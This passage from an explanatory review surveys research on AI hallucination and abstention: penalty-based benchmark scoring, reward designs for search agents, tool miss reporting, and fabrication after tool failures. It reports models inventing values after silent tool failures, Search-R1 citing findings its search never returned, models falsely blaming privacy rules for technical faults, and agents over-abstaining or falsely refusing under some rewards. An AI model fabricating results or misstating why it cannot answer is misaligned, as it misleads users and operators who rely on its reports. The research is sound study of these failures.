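The researchers propose that tests state their scoring rule in the question, and they call such tests "open-rubric". Their experiment with four models, described earlier, also tested whether this scoring would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces errors. The method has the model answer a question twice and then judge whether the two answers agree. If they agree, the model gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

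The table shows the effect when the question did not state any scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores.

| Model | Right without check | Right with check | Wrong without check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

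The check removed about two to four wrong answers for each right answer lost. But accuracy fell for all four models, so a team that looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

When questions came with a stated penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score. GPT-5, for example, went from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question. With no penalty, abstaining makes no sense, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers. Accuracy then rose by one or two percentage points, which shows the value of a second attempt but not of abstention.

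Stating the rule also helped models that did not use the check. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told that errors carried no penalty, because it had previously abstained on about a third of the questions. With a stated penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

### Objections to penalising errors

One objection is that any penalty is arbitrary. Testing each model at several penalties reduces this problem, but ranking models by one number on a leaderboard still requires deciding how much weight to give each penalty.

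Another difficulty is overconfidence, which stating the rule did not eliminate in the four models tested. Some tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, separately measure calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its results. But a model that answered every question wrongly with a stated confidence of 0% would be perfectly calibrated, so measuring calibration cannot replace penalising wrong answers.

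Developers may also ignore the new scores. SimpleQA already counts abstentions separately, but developers often quote only accuracy, which its creators did not intend. This may be changing. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's test results and risks, includes a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer.

Three of the four researchers work or have worked for OpenAI, and their SimpleQA comparison favours a newer OpenAI model over an older one. The argument about scoring does not depend on that comparison, since anyone can check the arithmetic. However, the proposed tests might not make assistants more honest in ordinary use, because a model could learn to be cautious only when a question states a penalty. The experiment did not involve training any model on such questions.

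### The default "can't answer" pathway

Scoring may explain why a model learns to guess, but it does not explain what happens inside the model when it guesses. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts.

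Researchers asked a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it answered "basketball". It declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. The researchers found "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress this default and allow an answer. To test this explanation, the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features in the question about Michael Batkin. The model then claimed that he played chess.

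Errors can occur when a model recognises a name but cannot recall the requested fact. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Recognising his name had apparently suppressed its default of declining to answer, even though the model could not recall one of his papers.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the features changed the answer. But it comes from a few short prompts to one older model. The researchers found the method's explanation satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the model's computation. The prompts also tested what the model had learned in training, so they do not show whether search results can suppress the default in the same way.

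### Rewarding search agents for abstaining

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts each question many times, and training makes the attempts that earned more reward more likely in future. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which has the same fault as an accuracy test. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, add a reward for abstention that depends on the question:

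- a right answer earns 1;
- a wrong answer earns 0;
- an abstention earns 1 − p^γ − P.

Here p is the chance that an ordinary version of the agent, trained without abstention, gets the question right. The researchers estimate p before training and raise any value below 0.05 to 0.05. The factor γ, which they call "courage", lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value makes abstaining less rewarding.

Suppose γ is 0.2 and P is 0. Abstaining earns 1 − 0.5^0.2 = 0.13 on a question that the agent gets right half the time, and 0.45 on one that it gets right 5% of the time. If the agent's chance of being right is p, answering earns p on average, so answering is better when p is above about 0.25. With γ = 1, the threshold is 0.5. The courage factor is another way to set the penalty for a wrong answer. A factor of 0.2 is equivalent to a penalty of about 0.33, and a factor of 1 to a penalty of 1.

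The last term, P, corrects the agent if it abstains too much or too little. For each batch of questions, the researchers compare the actual abstention rate with an expected rate, which is the average of 1 − p^γ. P rises if the agent abstains too often, which can lower the reward for abstaining to as little as −1, and becomes negative if it abstains too rarely, which can raise that reward to as much as 1.

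Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, to search Wikipedia for answers to questions that need several facts. It first learned from 5,000 example searches by a stronger model. The table gives results per 100 test questions. The last two columns, which are not from the paper, apply the penalties used earlier.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 3 |
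|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 | 11.6 | −75.6 |
| Depends on question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 | 25.0 | −30.8 |
| Depends on question, γ = 1 | 45.8 | 15.9 | 38.3 | 29.9 | −1.9 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 | 21.5 | −33.1 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8 | 14.1 | 42.1 | 29.7 | 1.5 |

The researchers prefer γ = 0.2, which raises average selective accuracy from 55.9% to 66.2%. Compared with a fixed reward of 0.2, it gives about four more right answers per 100 questions and almost the same number of wrong ones. This advantage shrinks when errors are more harmful. At a penalty of 1, the fixed reward of 0.6 does about as well as γ = 1, and at a penalty of 3 it does slightly better. The researchers chose γ using a different measure, the harmonic mean of accuracy and selective accuracy, which gives higher scores to agents that answer more often.

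A fixed reward for abstaining is much riskier if the agent has not seen example searches first. In that case, a reward of just 0.05 made the agent abstain on 99.9% of questions and answer none correctly. Abstaining takes one step and always earns the reward, while searching takes several steps and may earn nothing, so the agent stopped searching before it had learned to search well.

Adding unanswerable questions to the training data, without rewarding abstention on other questions, gave erratic results. When unanswerable questions made up 30% of the training questions, the agent that had not seen example searches abstained on 52% of the test questions, while the agent that had seen them abstained on less than 2%.

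Zhang and colleagues do not report a false-refusal rate, but their totals give a rough estimate. With γ = 0.2, the agent abstained on 18 more questions per 100 and got 2.3 fewer right. If its other answers stayed the same, about one in eight of the added abstentions replaced a right answer. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 50.8% on one of the three question sets, 2WikiMultiHopQA, but rose slightly on the other two, HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

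The method could also treat users unequally. Language models tend to know less about minority cultures and less widely used languages, so p would be lower for questions about them and the reward for abstaining would be higher. The researchers acknowledge that people who ask about these subjects might repeatedly get "not enough information". That is safer than an invented answer, but it could widen existing gaps in access to information.

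### Teaching an agent how to decide

A reward at the end of a search shows the agent whether its result was good, but not how it should have reached its decision. *KbSD* (Feng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) adds examples of the reasoning. It first sorts the training questions by whether the model can answer without searching and whether the search results are good enough, and sets a target behaviour for each combination.

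| | Good search results | Poor search results |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Combine memory and results | Use memory |
| Model does not know the answer | Use results | Abstain |

The model counts as knowing an answer if it gets the question right in at least 60% of attempts without searching. At each step of a search, the agent's reward is

answer score (last step only) + 0.2 × tool-use score + behaviour score − φ

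The tool-use score rewards valid searches, and the behaviour score rewards taking the action recommended in the table. The penalty φ applies only if the agent refuses a question that it should answer according to the table, so it discourages false refusals.

The examples come from a second copy of the same model, which acts as a teacher. The teacher receives hints the agent does not have, such as the right answer and the target behaviour, and writes out its reasoning. The agent learns to produce similar reasoning without the hints.

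Feng and colleagues measure success by an "unreliability rate", which is 1 − (F1 + refusal rate), where F1 measures how well the answers match the correct ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model, their method had an average unreliability rate of 41.18% across nine tests, compared with 57.99% for KbPO, an earlier method that uses rewards but no teacher. In a separate comparison using a smaller model and five tests, removing the teacher's examples raised the rate from 46.5% to 61.9%.

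This measure counts every refusal as a success, so an agent that refuses everything, with an F1 of 0 and a refusal rate of 1, gets a perfect unreliability rate of 0. An agent with an F1 of 0.5 and a refusal rate of 0.1 scores 40%, the same as a much less helpful agent with an F1 of 0.2 and a refusal rate of 0.4. The researchers say that their agent kept refusals low on easier questions, but they do not report a false-refusal rate. The results are therefore weak evidence that it learned when to abstain, although it clearly made fewer unsupported attempts.

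The agent behaved well in one of their examples and badly in another. The first question, about an opera conductor, combined so many conditions that it had no valid answer. After four searches, the agent dropped its first candidate and said that it did not know. The second question asked which organisation the Australian submarine HMAS AE1 belonged to. The agent ran ten searches before answering with the Royal Australian Navy, which the question had already mentioned.

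### What developers' written rules ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* summarises the December 2025 version as ranking a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. The first version, published in May 2024, gave a more detailed ranking, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under that ranking, a wrong answer is worse than no answer even if it is hedged.

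Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the values and character the company wants its Claude models to have. It says Claude should admit uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also says that unhelpful answers have real downsides and that Claude should not be deliberately vague, so it does not support abstaining whenever Claude has any doubt.

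Neither document states how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. OpenAI's ranking is consistent with any penalty above zero, so it allows a model to answer when it has a 5% chance of being right or only when it has at least a 95% chance. Developers therefore still have to choose a threshold for answering when they train and test their models.

### Accuracy and admitting ignorance on AA-Omniscience

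One test that penalizes wrong answers is *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its factual questions cover many fields. The main score, which runs from −100 to 100, is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. Another measure, the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right.

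In the first results, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, while Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon had the highest main score, at 13 points. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the 40 models then tested scored above zero.

Gemini 3 Pro reached this score despite rarely admitting ignorance. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. It describes the hallucination rate as a share of all answers, which cannot be right because the two percentages add up to more than 100%. The benchmark defines the rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. The model therefore answered 88% of the remaining 46% wrongly, or about 40% of all questions,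 and abstained on only about 6%.

Two later sets of results from Artificial Analysis show a different leader on each measure.

| Results from | Highest accuracy | Highest main score | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the release of GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | Grok 4.20, 17% |
| After the release of GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |

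In the earlier results, Artificial Analysis gives GPT-5.5 a main score of 20 despite its record accuracy. The difference between its accuracy and its score implies that about 37% of its responses were wrong and 6% were abstentions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was no more than 56% accurate, so at most about 23% of its responses were wrong. It came first because it made fewer errors, even though it gave slightly fewer correct answers.

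The later results from Artificial Analysis are closer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy and a main score of 43, one point behind GPT-6 Astra. Those figures imply that Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and abstained on 9%, a hallucination rate of about 73%. These scores cannot be compared with those from the test's next version. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores although the models had not changed.

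MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. This means that it abstained on almost every question it did not get right. Kalai and colleagues explain why this can be easier for a small model. A model that knows no Māori can decline every question in that language, while one that knows a little has to judge each question separately. But a low hallucination rate does not show that a model is useful, because a model that always abstained would have a rate of zero.

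A low hallucination rate does not show that the answers a model gives are reliable. Suppose a cautious model gets 20 of 100 questions right and 16 wrong, and abstains on 64. Its hallucination rate is 20%, far below the 73% for Claude Fable 5.1. Yet 44% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with about 26% for Claude Fable 5.1.

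## What do AI assistants do when their search tool finds nothing?

When their search tool finds nothing relevant, many AI assistants still answer, using an irrelevant passage or what they learned in training. Some abstain far more often if the tool reports that it found nothing, but others, including stronger models, hardly change. The tool's report can also be wrong, because it may return nothing after processing the query incorrectly, and assistants rarely detect this error.

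### A search tool that reports a miss

Chandradevan and colleagues changed a search tool so that it could report a miss instead of returning its usual passages. They ran every question twice, once with the complete index (the answerable version) and once with a filter (the unanswerable version). The filter removed all passages from the Wikipedia articles that held the answer, about 30 per question, and any other passage that contained the answer's wording. The researchers scanned all 266,969 passages that agents saw in the unanswerable version and found no answer in any of them, so a right answer there could come only from the model's training.

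The questions came from two public sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each HotpotQA question needs several facts to answer. The researchers kept only questions whose answers the tool could find in the full index but not after the removal. This left 257 of 2,837 Natural Questions and 783 of 5,918 HotpotQA questions, from which they drew 300.

Seven unmodified agents could each search up to eight times per question. Search-R1 kept the prompt that its developers had designed for it. The other six had instructions to write "unknown" if they could not answer, so they always had the option to abstain. In the unanswerable version, the tool returned either its usual passages or one of five responses:

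- a bare code meaning "no result";
- an empty list;
- an explanation, which added to the code that the tool had found nothing reliable and that the index might lack the information;
- the same explanation with advice to try another query or answer "unknown";
- the usual passages with a low-confidence warning above them.

In the main test, the researchers told the tool which questions were unanswerable, so its reports were always right.

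With the usual passages, every agent gave many wrong answers, and 65% of these copied a phrase from an irrelevant passage. The explanation had a large effect on three agents: Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Their average abstention rate rose from 24.4% to 83.7%, and their rate of wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. A general instruction to answer "unknown" when the results held no evidence raised abstention only to 32.3%.

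| What the tool returned | Abstention, average of the three agents | Haiku 4.5, Natural Questions | Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual passages | 24.4% | 15.6% | 40.7% |
| Passages with a warning | 29.2% | 17.5% | 41.3% |
| Empty list | 79.4% | 25.3% | 71.7% |
| Bare code | 79.5% | 25.3% | 74.0% |
| Explanation | 83.7% | 34.2% | 80.3% |
| Explanation with advice | 92.5% | 69.6% | 91.7% |

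Replacing the irrelevant passages with an empty list raised average abstention by 55 percentage points. The explanation added about 4 more, and the advice another 9. A warning had little effect when the passages were left in. For Haiku on Natural Questions, however, the advice had a larger effect than everything else combined.

The advice also reduced the number of searches. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B averaged 1.4 searches per question with the usual passages and 4.1 with the explanation, because it kept rewording a query that could not succeed. With the advice, it averaged 1.7.

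### Agents that answered anyway

Search-R1 abstained on less than 1% of unanswerable questions after the explanation. Its developers had trained it with a reward for matching the right answer exactly, so it never received a reward for answering "unknown". The tool's reports made it search more, from 2.9 to 4.6 times per question on Natural Questions, but about 94% of its final answers were still wrong. In 72% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer, its reasoning described a finding that the tool had never returned, as in the *Hamlet* example.

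The average abstention rate of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also rose only slightly, from 1.4% to 3.2%. They answered from memory instead, getting 39% of the unanswerable questions right and 43% wrong.

The general instruction worked better than the tool's report for these two models, raising abstention to 17.3%. But abstentions replaced different kinds of answers in each model. The table shows averages of the published results for both question sets, from tests in which the tool returned its usual passages.

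| | Right from memory | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5, no instruction | 31.7% | 41.4% | 1.6% |
| Sonnet 5.5, with instruction | 28.4% | 35.2% | 14.0% |
| Opus 5.5, no instruction | 41.5% | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Opus 5.5, with instruction | 25.6% | 47.3% | 20.7% |

The rows do not add up to 100% because some runs, including about a quarter of Sonnet's, ended with neither an answer nor an abstention. With the instruction, Sonnet lost about one right answer for every two wrong ones it avoided, whereas Opus lost about four right answers for every wrong one it avoided. The instruction is therefore worthwhile for Opus only if a wrong answer does at least four times as much harm as a right one does good, or if the operator doesn't want any answers from memory.

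### Is an answer from memory honest?

An answer from memory is honest if the assistant believes it and makes clear that it came from memory. A user who sees an assistant search will probably assume that the answer is based on the search results. If the search found nothing and the assistant doesn't say so, the answer fails Joshi's test because it implies something false, even if the answer itself is correct.

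The two Claude models were right in slightly less than half of the answers they gave after the search tool reported a miss. Users would want to know that such an answer has no source, so that they can check it before relying on it. An assistant can reasonably leave this out for facts it almost never gets wrong, since people rarely say how they know something and nobody expects a source for the capital of France.

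An assistant that abstained on all these questions would also withhold its correct answers. It could instead write, "My search found nothing on this. From memory, I think it was Polonius, but I haven't confirmed it." The user then gets the answer and knows how far to trust it. This wording is useful only if the assistant reserves it for such cases.

The study doesn't show whether the Claude models were dishonest, because it scored only a short final answer, and a model could have named its source in the text above that answer. Search-R1's invented findings are a clearer case of dishonesty.

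### What realistic detectors achieved

An ordinary search tool has no researcher to tell it when a search has failed, so it needs a detector. Chandradevan and colleagues tried four inside the tool:

- query performance prediction, based on 14 statistics of the keyword scores;
- a cross-encoder, with a threshold meant to cause false refusals on at most 5% of answerable questions;
- the same cross-encoder with a limit of 10%;
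- a language-model judge that removes passages unable to support an answer, and reports a miss if none are left.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. Each cell gives the figure for Natural Questions, then HotpotQA. If the tool reported a miss at least once while the agent was working on an unanswerable question, that counts as a caught miss. If the question was answerable, it counts as a false refusal.

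| Detector | Misses caught | False refusals | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 15%, 12% |
| Score statistics | 16%, 37% | 5%, 7% | 26%, 26% |
| Cross-encoder, 5% limit | 26%, 39% | 4%, 6% | 29%, 32% |
| Cross-encoder, 10% limit | 46%, 61% | 8%, 11% | 45%, 45% |
| Language-model judge | 61%, 71% | 28%, 34% | 54%, 57% |
| Always right | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 91%, 97% |

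The judge caught the most misses but also wrongly reported a miss on about three in ten answerable questions. This lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on those questions by only about one percentage point, probably because many of the blocked searches would not have led to a right answer. Other agents lost more accuracy. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B fell from 32% to 24% and Haiku from 54% to 45%. Haiku searched about six times per question there, which gave the judge more chances to make a mistake, and it received a false refusal on 52% of answerable questions.

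The researchers conclude that the detector is the weak point for agents that respond to the tool's reports. This fits Haiku less well than Qwen3-8B, whose abstention rate rose steadily as the detectors caught more misses. On HotpotQA, the looser cross-encoder reported at least one miss on 85% of unanswerable questions, but Haiku's abstention rate rose only from 41% to 45%. One report probably has little effect when several other searches return passages. A detector for an agent that searches many times may therefore need to judge all the searches together.

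The test has other limits. The researchers created the gaps by deleting articles about known facts, so the models could often remember the answers, which would be harder with private records or last week's news. They set the detectors' thresholds using only Qwen3-8B's queries. They also scored answers by matching text, which can count a correct answer as wrong, so the true error rates may be lower. The researchers say this does not affect the differences between conditions.

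### When a tool fails but reports success

Assistants also use tools that look up single values, such as an account balance. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model does when such a tool returns nothing usable. Its 1,024 test items cover 16 invented company systems and eight types of failure. The model had to call the tool, and repeated calls failed in the same way, so retrying could not help.

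The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 688 items that asked for something the tool was supposed to provide. A reply counted as dishonest if it gave, without a warning, a value that the tool's result did not support, or if it invented a reason for not giving a value. With a typical business prompt, 14.1% of replies were dishonest. The rate depended mainly on whether the tool reported the failure.

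| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| Error: server fault | 0.0% |
| Error: timeout | 0.0% |
| "OK", with the value cut off | 3.5% |
| "OK", with no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", without the required field | 14.0% |
| "OK", with an outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| "OK", with garbled text as the value | 23.3% |
| "OK", with "[REDACTED]" as the value | 45.3% |

These replies differ in how much harm they could do. Some gave a made-up but plausible balance. Others repeated the garbled text or the placeholder as though it were the balance, an error a user would probably spot. The table does not separate the two kinds.

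The dishonest rate varied somewhat with the prompt. It was 10.2% without the instruction to base the answer on the tool's value, and 12.1% with a stronger version of that instruction. The researchers also tested prompts that come with three popular toolkits for building agents. The rates ranged from 12.1% with smolagents to 24.7% with CrewAI, although the CrewAI test used a simpler procedure and is not directly comparable. They read the prompts of nine toolkits and found no instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

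The most effective remedy was to require the model to write a line before its answer marking the retrieval as "OK" or "FAILED". This cut dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.9%. Telling the model to check the result, without giving it a way to report failure, cut them only to 6.5%. The status line also worked with the toolkits' own prompts, though less well. On the systems set aside for the final test, CrewAI's rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1%.

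But a model that wrote "FAILED" every time would have scored perfectly, because every tool call in the test failed. A developer who adds the line should check how often the model writes "FAILED" when the tool returns a good result. The judge also came from the same family as the tested model, and the researchers compared its labels with a person's on only 30 items.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found a similar pattern with four agents. They replaced the result of the same tool call with three responses and graded the final answers. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs after partial data, 19.8% after a valid but empty result and 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total instead of the correct $48,750.

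Partial data has much the same effect as irrelevant passages, since both give the model something to build an answer from. In a wider set of 2,100 runs with faulty tools, an instruction never to fabricate lowered the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%. It did not help with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that has not noticed that rows are missing has no reason to think the instruction applies.

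### Blaming a policy for a technical failure

An assistant can also admit that it has no answer but give a false reason. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, sent 30 routine requests to four older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3). The requests involved 12 business tools that silently returned empty, incomplete or malformed data. With a neutral prompt, a model blamed a rule or restriction in one of 396 valid runs (0.25%).

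Singh then added a common type of safety instruction, which told the models to prioritise privacy and not to share restricted information. The number rose to 15 of 380 runs (3.95%). Nine of the 15 concerned medical records. When asked for a patient's allergy history, one model replied that privacy and security protocols prevented access, but the tool had returned no usable record, and no rule prohibited the lookup.

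A nurse who gets this reply may spend time requesting permission for a record that the system failed to load. The operator may mistake the reply for a proper policy refusal and leave the tool broken. The sample is small, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2% to 6.4%, but all four models changed in the same direction.

The restriction an assistant cites when it refuses a request is sometimes real. In the study by Sethi and colleagues, the judge often marked a refusal as unfaithful even when the tool did not offer the requested information. A human annotator checked ten of these labels and confirmed none. Testers therefore need to know what a tool can do before they call a stated restriction false.

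Singh's most prominent figure, a fabrication rate of 56.6% with the neutral prompt, includes some replies that may be accurate. One example is "there is no profile data available", given for a user whose lookup returned a null value, a marker for missing data. The reply may accurately report what the tool returned, but whether the user really has no profile data depends on why the data was missing.

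### False emptiness

A tool produces false emptiness when it returns nothing although matching records exist, as when the Eastmere directory's filter misses the "coeliac-friendly" bakery. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, studied the same fault in commercial tools that AI agents call. They sent four searches to one database of people at companies:

| Job level | Company size | Results |
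|---|---|---|
| vp | "51,200" | 28,417 |
| vice_president | "51,200" | 0 |
| vp | "51-200" | 160,884 |
| vp | No filter | 160,884 |

The database uses "vp" for vice presidents, so "vice_president" matched nobody. It also requires a comma in the size range. Given a hyphen, it ignored the range and returned as many people as a search with no size filter. It reported success in every case. A caller who saw only the second row might conclude that companies of this size have no vice presidents.

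Tools were more likely to reject a bad value when their publisher had listed the permitted values in a form that software can check, rather than only in a sentence for human readers. Li and colleagues sent faulty values to live tools from 27 vendors. Tools with checkable rules returned an error in all 111 cases, while tools with rules only in prose failed without reporting an error in 44 of 61. In a separate survey of 721,320 published parameters, only 15.2% had any rule that software could check.

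The researchers then gave 12 models ordinary requests and ran the resulting searches on live tools. One tool's description of its department filter gave a single example, "executive", although the tool accepted at least 17 values. All 88 calls that used this filter failed silently. When the researchers listed every accepted value in the tool's definition, none of 89 calls failed.

Of 192 runs followed through to the agent's final answer, 94 ended with zero rows. The agent retried with a different value in only 11 of these, and no retry recovered any results. A typical agent tried "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity", but the database listed these people under "it". More synonyms were unlikely to help, because the agent had no way to learn which terms the database used.

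In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that nothing existed, and in 28% it did so without caution. In 12% it invented a figure. One model answered from memory that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies, without mentioning that the tool had returned nothing.

An assistant that sincerely says "there are none" can be wrong, because the closed-world assumption, that anything not found does not exist, does not hold for its search tool. In the same situation, "I found nobody listed under 'security'" would have been true.

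When a filtered search returns nothing, an agent can quickly check the filter by repeating the search without it. If the unfiltered search returns millions of rows, the filter value may be the problem. The agent must not then present the unfiltered results as an answer to the original question. One agent in the study removed its filter and received 42,619,384 rows.

Sometimes a mismatched search returns the wrong items instead of an empty result. A car database described its condition filter as "used or new", although the filter also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When users asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" in all 23 calls and got plausible cars of the wrong kind. This kind of unlabelled substitute is harder to notice than an empty list.

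These experiments show how false empty results arise, but not how common they are. The agent tests covered only three vendors, and two of them produced no false empty results in 355 calls. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, whose service they used to reach the tools. They disclose this and have published the record of every call.

### Do agents know when to stop searching?

Some questions have no answer, and an agent should recognise this and stop searching. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* tests this with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable ones concern unknown facts, rest on false premises or leave out essential details, as in "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. The paper tested nine models on every question, with and without a search tool.

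With search, the models' average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but their average abstention rate on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of that fall, because its rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models' abstention rate fell by only about 2.5 points on average, while their accuracy rose by almost 13 points.

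The average cost of a correct response also doubled, from 382 to 765 units. The study calculates this by dividing the total cost of all responses by the number of correct ones, including correct abstentions. Each generated token (a word or part of a word) costs 1 unit, each input token 0.25 and each search 500. With o4-mini, an OpenAI model, accuracy peaked at about seven permitted searches, while abstention kept falling as the limit rose to 19.

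Six models abstained on 89% to 99% of questions when all the relevant evidence in their search results suggested that the question had no answer, compared with 16% to 20% when all of it seemed to support an answer. The questions in the two groups differed, so the evidence may not explain the whole gap. But people seldom publish pages about what nobody knows, and only 13% to 22% of the documents returned suggested that a question was unanswerable.

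The researchers added such documents to the collection, but average abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%, perhaps because the documents ranked too low for the agents to see. A miss report from the tool avoids this problem because it isn't ranked against other pages. But it would not catch every question of this type, since a search about Georgia returns many relevant pages.

*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the task harder by placing the unanswerable part inside a chain of two to five steps. One example is "Which party will the 2075 mayor of Marie Curie's birthplace belong to?" An agent can find the birthplace, but it should stop at the mayor instead of going on to name a party. The benchmark has 889 such questions, with the unanswerable step at the beginning, middle or end of the chain.

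A response counted as correct only if the agent declined, asked for clarification or challenged the question for the right reason. The best of ten models, Qwen3.5-397B, did so on 42.9% of the questions when it could search. Search lowered the other nine models' scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 31.6% to 17.0% and GPT-5.4 from 28.5% to 25.2%. With search, GPT-5.4 answered 72.7% of the questions as though they had an answer.

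All ten models did best when the break came at the end of the chain. When it came earlier, they still had the remaining steps to work on. They also handled false premises best (17% to 59% correct) and missing details worst (1% to 12%), perhaps because an agent can find evidence against a false claim by searching, but can't find out that way which Georgia the user meant.

When the models did decline, they gave the right reason in 85% to 98% of cases, which suggests that they often fail to act on a problem they can describe. But the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, did not tell them they could abstain and used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Deployed assistants with better instructions may do better. About one in ten of the benchmark's questions also failed the researchers' own quality criteria in a manual check.

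Chandradevan and colleagues also cite *Agentic Abstention*, a 2026 paper by Luo, Wen and Wang, for the finding that unmodified agents rarely stop when no answer is available.

### How a tool should report a miss

These studies support designing search tools to mark a miss clearly and leave out the passages they would usually return. A warning above the usual passages raised abstention by 5 percentage points, while an empty list raised it by 55. The tool should also use different codes for "no match", "technical fault", "unknown filter value" and "access denied", because an assistant that receives only an empty list has to guess which of these happened.

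The second rule is to explain the empty result and tell the assistant what it may do next. In the tests, this guidance worked best in the tool's own message for Haiku and the Qwen models, and in the general instructions for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Developers therefore need to test it on the model they use, with both answerable and unanswerable questions. In *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026), Tan, Yu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 written guidance on unanswerable questions. On one set of questions, acceptable replies to unanswerable ones rose from 20% to 61%, but accuracy on answerable ones fell from 51% to 45%.

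The third rule is to show what the tool searched: the collection, the query, every filter and any filter it ignored. If a value is invalid, the tool should return an error that lists the valid ones. The evidence for this rule is less direct. Li and colleagues showed that agents choose correct values when they can see the full list, but none of these studies tested whether users catch more mistakes when an assistant shows them its search.

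For the Eastmere query, an assistant that follows these rules could write, "I searched the Eastmere directory for bakeries tagged 'gluten-free' with Sunday hours and found none. Some owners use 'coeliac-friendly' instead. Shall I try that?" This answer is true even if the bakery exists, and the suggested search would find it.

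## Do users punish a system for saying it found nothing?

Some users do, at least in what they say. In one experiment, people said they wanted to use an AI search engine less when it expressed doubt in the first person, although they answered more questions correctly with it than with a version that never did. The experiment did not measure whether anyone stopped using the system, which is what companies worry about most.

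### The commercial case against "I don't know"

In September 2025, Wei Xing argued in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, that users would leave a chatbot that often said it did not know. He also argued that a chatbot needs extra computing power to estimate its own uncertainty.

The first argument is hard to dismiss because users notice every empty answer but miss many wrong ones. Suppose assistant A answers 100 questions and gets 27 wrong. Assistant B answers only 70 of them, gets 8 wrong and says "I don't know" to the other 30. If users notice one error in five, they see A fail about 5 times and B about 32 times. For B to seem better, an error they notice would have to annoy them about eight times as much as an empty answer. If they noticed every error, each would have to be only about 1.6 times as annoying.

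Competition adds to the pressure because a company that prefers honest answers may lose users to a rival whose assistant always answers. The rival's users may never learn how many of those answers were wrong.

How far this applies depends on how often users learn that an answer was wrong. Someone who relies on invented bakery hours may arrive to find the bakery closed, while someone who asks for a stranger's birthday may never discover the error. The argument is therefore strongest for questions people ask out of curiosity and weaker for questions whose answers they act on.

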